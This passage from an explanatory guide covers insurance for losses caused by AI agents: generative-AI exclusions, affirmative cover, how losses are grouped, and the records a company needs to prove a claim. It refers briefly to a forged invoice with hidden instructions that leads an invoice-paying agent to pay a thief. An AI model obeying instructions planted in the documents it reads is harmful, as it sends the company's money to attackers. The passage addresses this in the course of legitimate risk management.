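Insurers have started to exclude AI from these policies. New standard wording that took effect in the United States in January 2026 lets them exclude generative AI from general liability insurance, which covers harm to other people. The wording defines generative AI broadly enough to include an agent built on a language model. By July, US regulators had approved more than 80% of the exclusion forms insurers had submitted.

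By July 2026, companies could also buy explicit (or "affirmative") cover, either as an addition to an existing policy or as a separate one. Trout and colleagues describe separate policies with limits of up to $50 million, but found them expensive and often narrow. Zhu expects companies to combine several kinds of policy, because a loss from an agent may involve a cyberattack, a professional mistake and a faulty product at once.

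The invoice company needs to read the exclusions closely, because Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by a failure at the model provider, which insurers can't yet price. Such a policy would cover the company's ordinary losses of about $25,000 a month, which it can probably afford, but not a month in which it lost $1 million because the provider failed.

Xu and colleagues suggest an exclusion for harm that outsiders cause by manipulating an agent's inputs, unless the customer followed agreed checks. Losses from a forged invoice with hidden instructions would fall under this exclusion. They also want contracts to specify whether cover continues after the model changes, and to require a new assessment after a major upgrade.

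The way a policy groups losses can matter as much as what it excludes. Suppose a faulty update leads to 250 wrong payments of $4,000 each, and the policy has a $5,000 deductible and a $500,000 limit for each event. If each payment counts as a separate event, every loss is below the deductible and the insurer pays nothing. If the update counts as one event, the insurer pays the full $500,000. Before buying the policy, the company should get the insurer to agree in writing on how such losses will be grouped.

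### Evidence for a claim

To get paid, the company has to show what happened and that the policy covers it. It would need several of the records described in earlier sections:

| What the insurer will want to know | Record |
|---|---|
| Did the money leave, and did any come back? | Bank statement |
| Did the agent send it? | Tool-call record tied to the agent's own login |
| Was the agent doing work that the policy covers? | Delegation record and permission settings |
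| Which model and instructions was it using? | Model-call spans |
| What led it to pay? | The original email and PDF, and repeated tests of the step |
| Did the company follow the agreed checks? | Test results and records of calls to suppliers |

The cause of a loss is usually the hardest part of a claim to establish. Xu and colleagues consider a claim easy to verify when the logs directly show a harmful transaction, and hard to verify when someone has manipulated the agent's inputs. A payment to a thief can be both, because the company can prove the loss with a bank statement but may not be able to prove why the agent made the payment.

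An exclusion for failures at the model provider makes this harder, because the insurer has to decide whether the fault lay with the model or with the company's instructions and software. Trout and colleagues suggest giving the same input to the model without the company's software. If the model still makes the same mistake, the provider is more likely to be responsible.

That test requires the original input and the same model version, which the provider may have withdrawn by the time a supplier complains. The company should therefore run the test as soon as it suspects a loss, save every response, and keep the email and PDF until the insurer has settled the claim.
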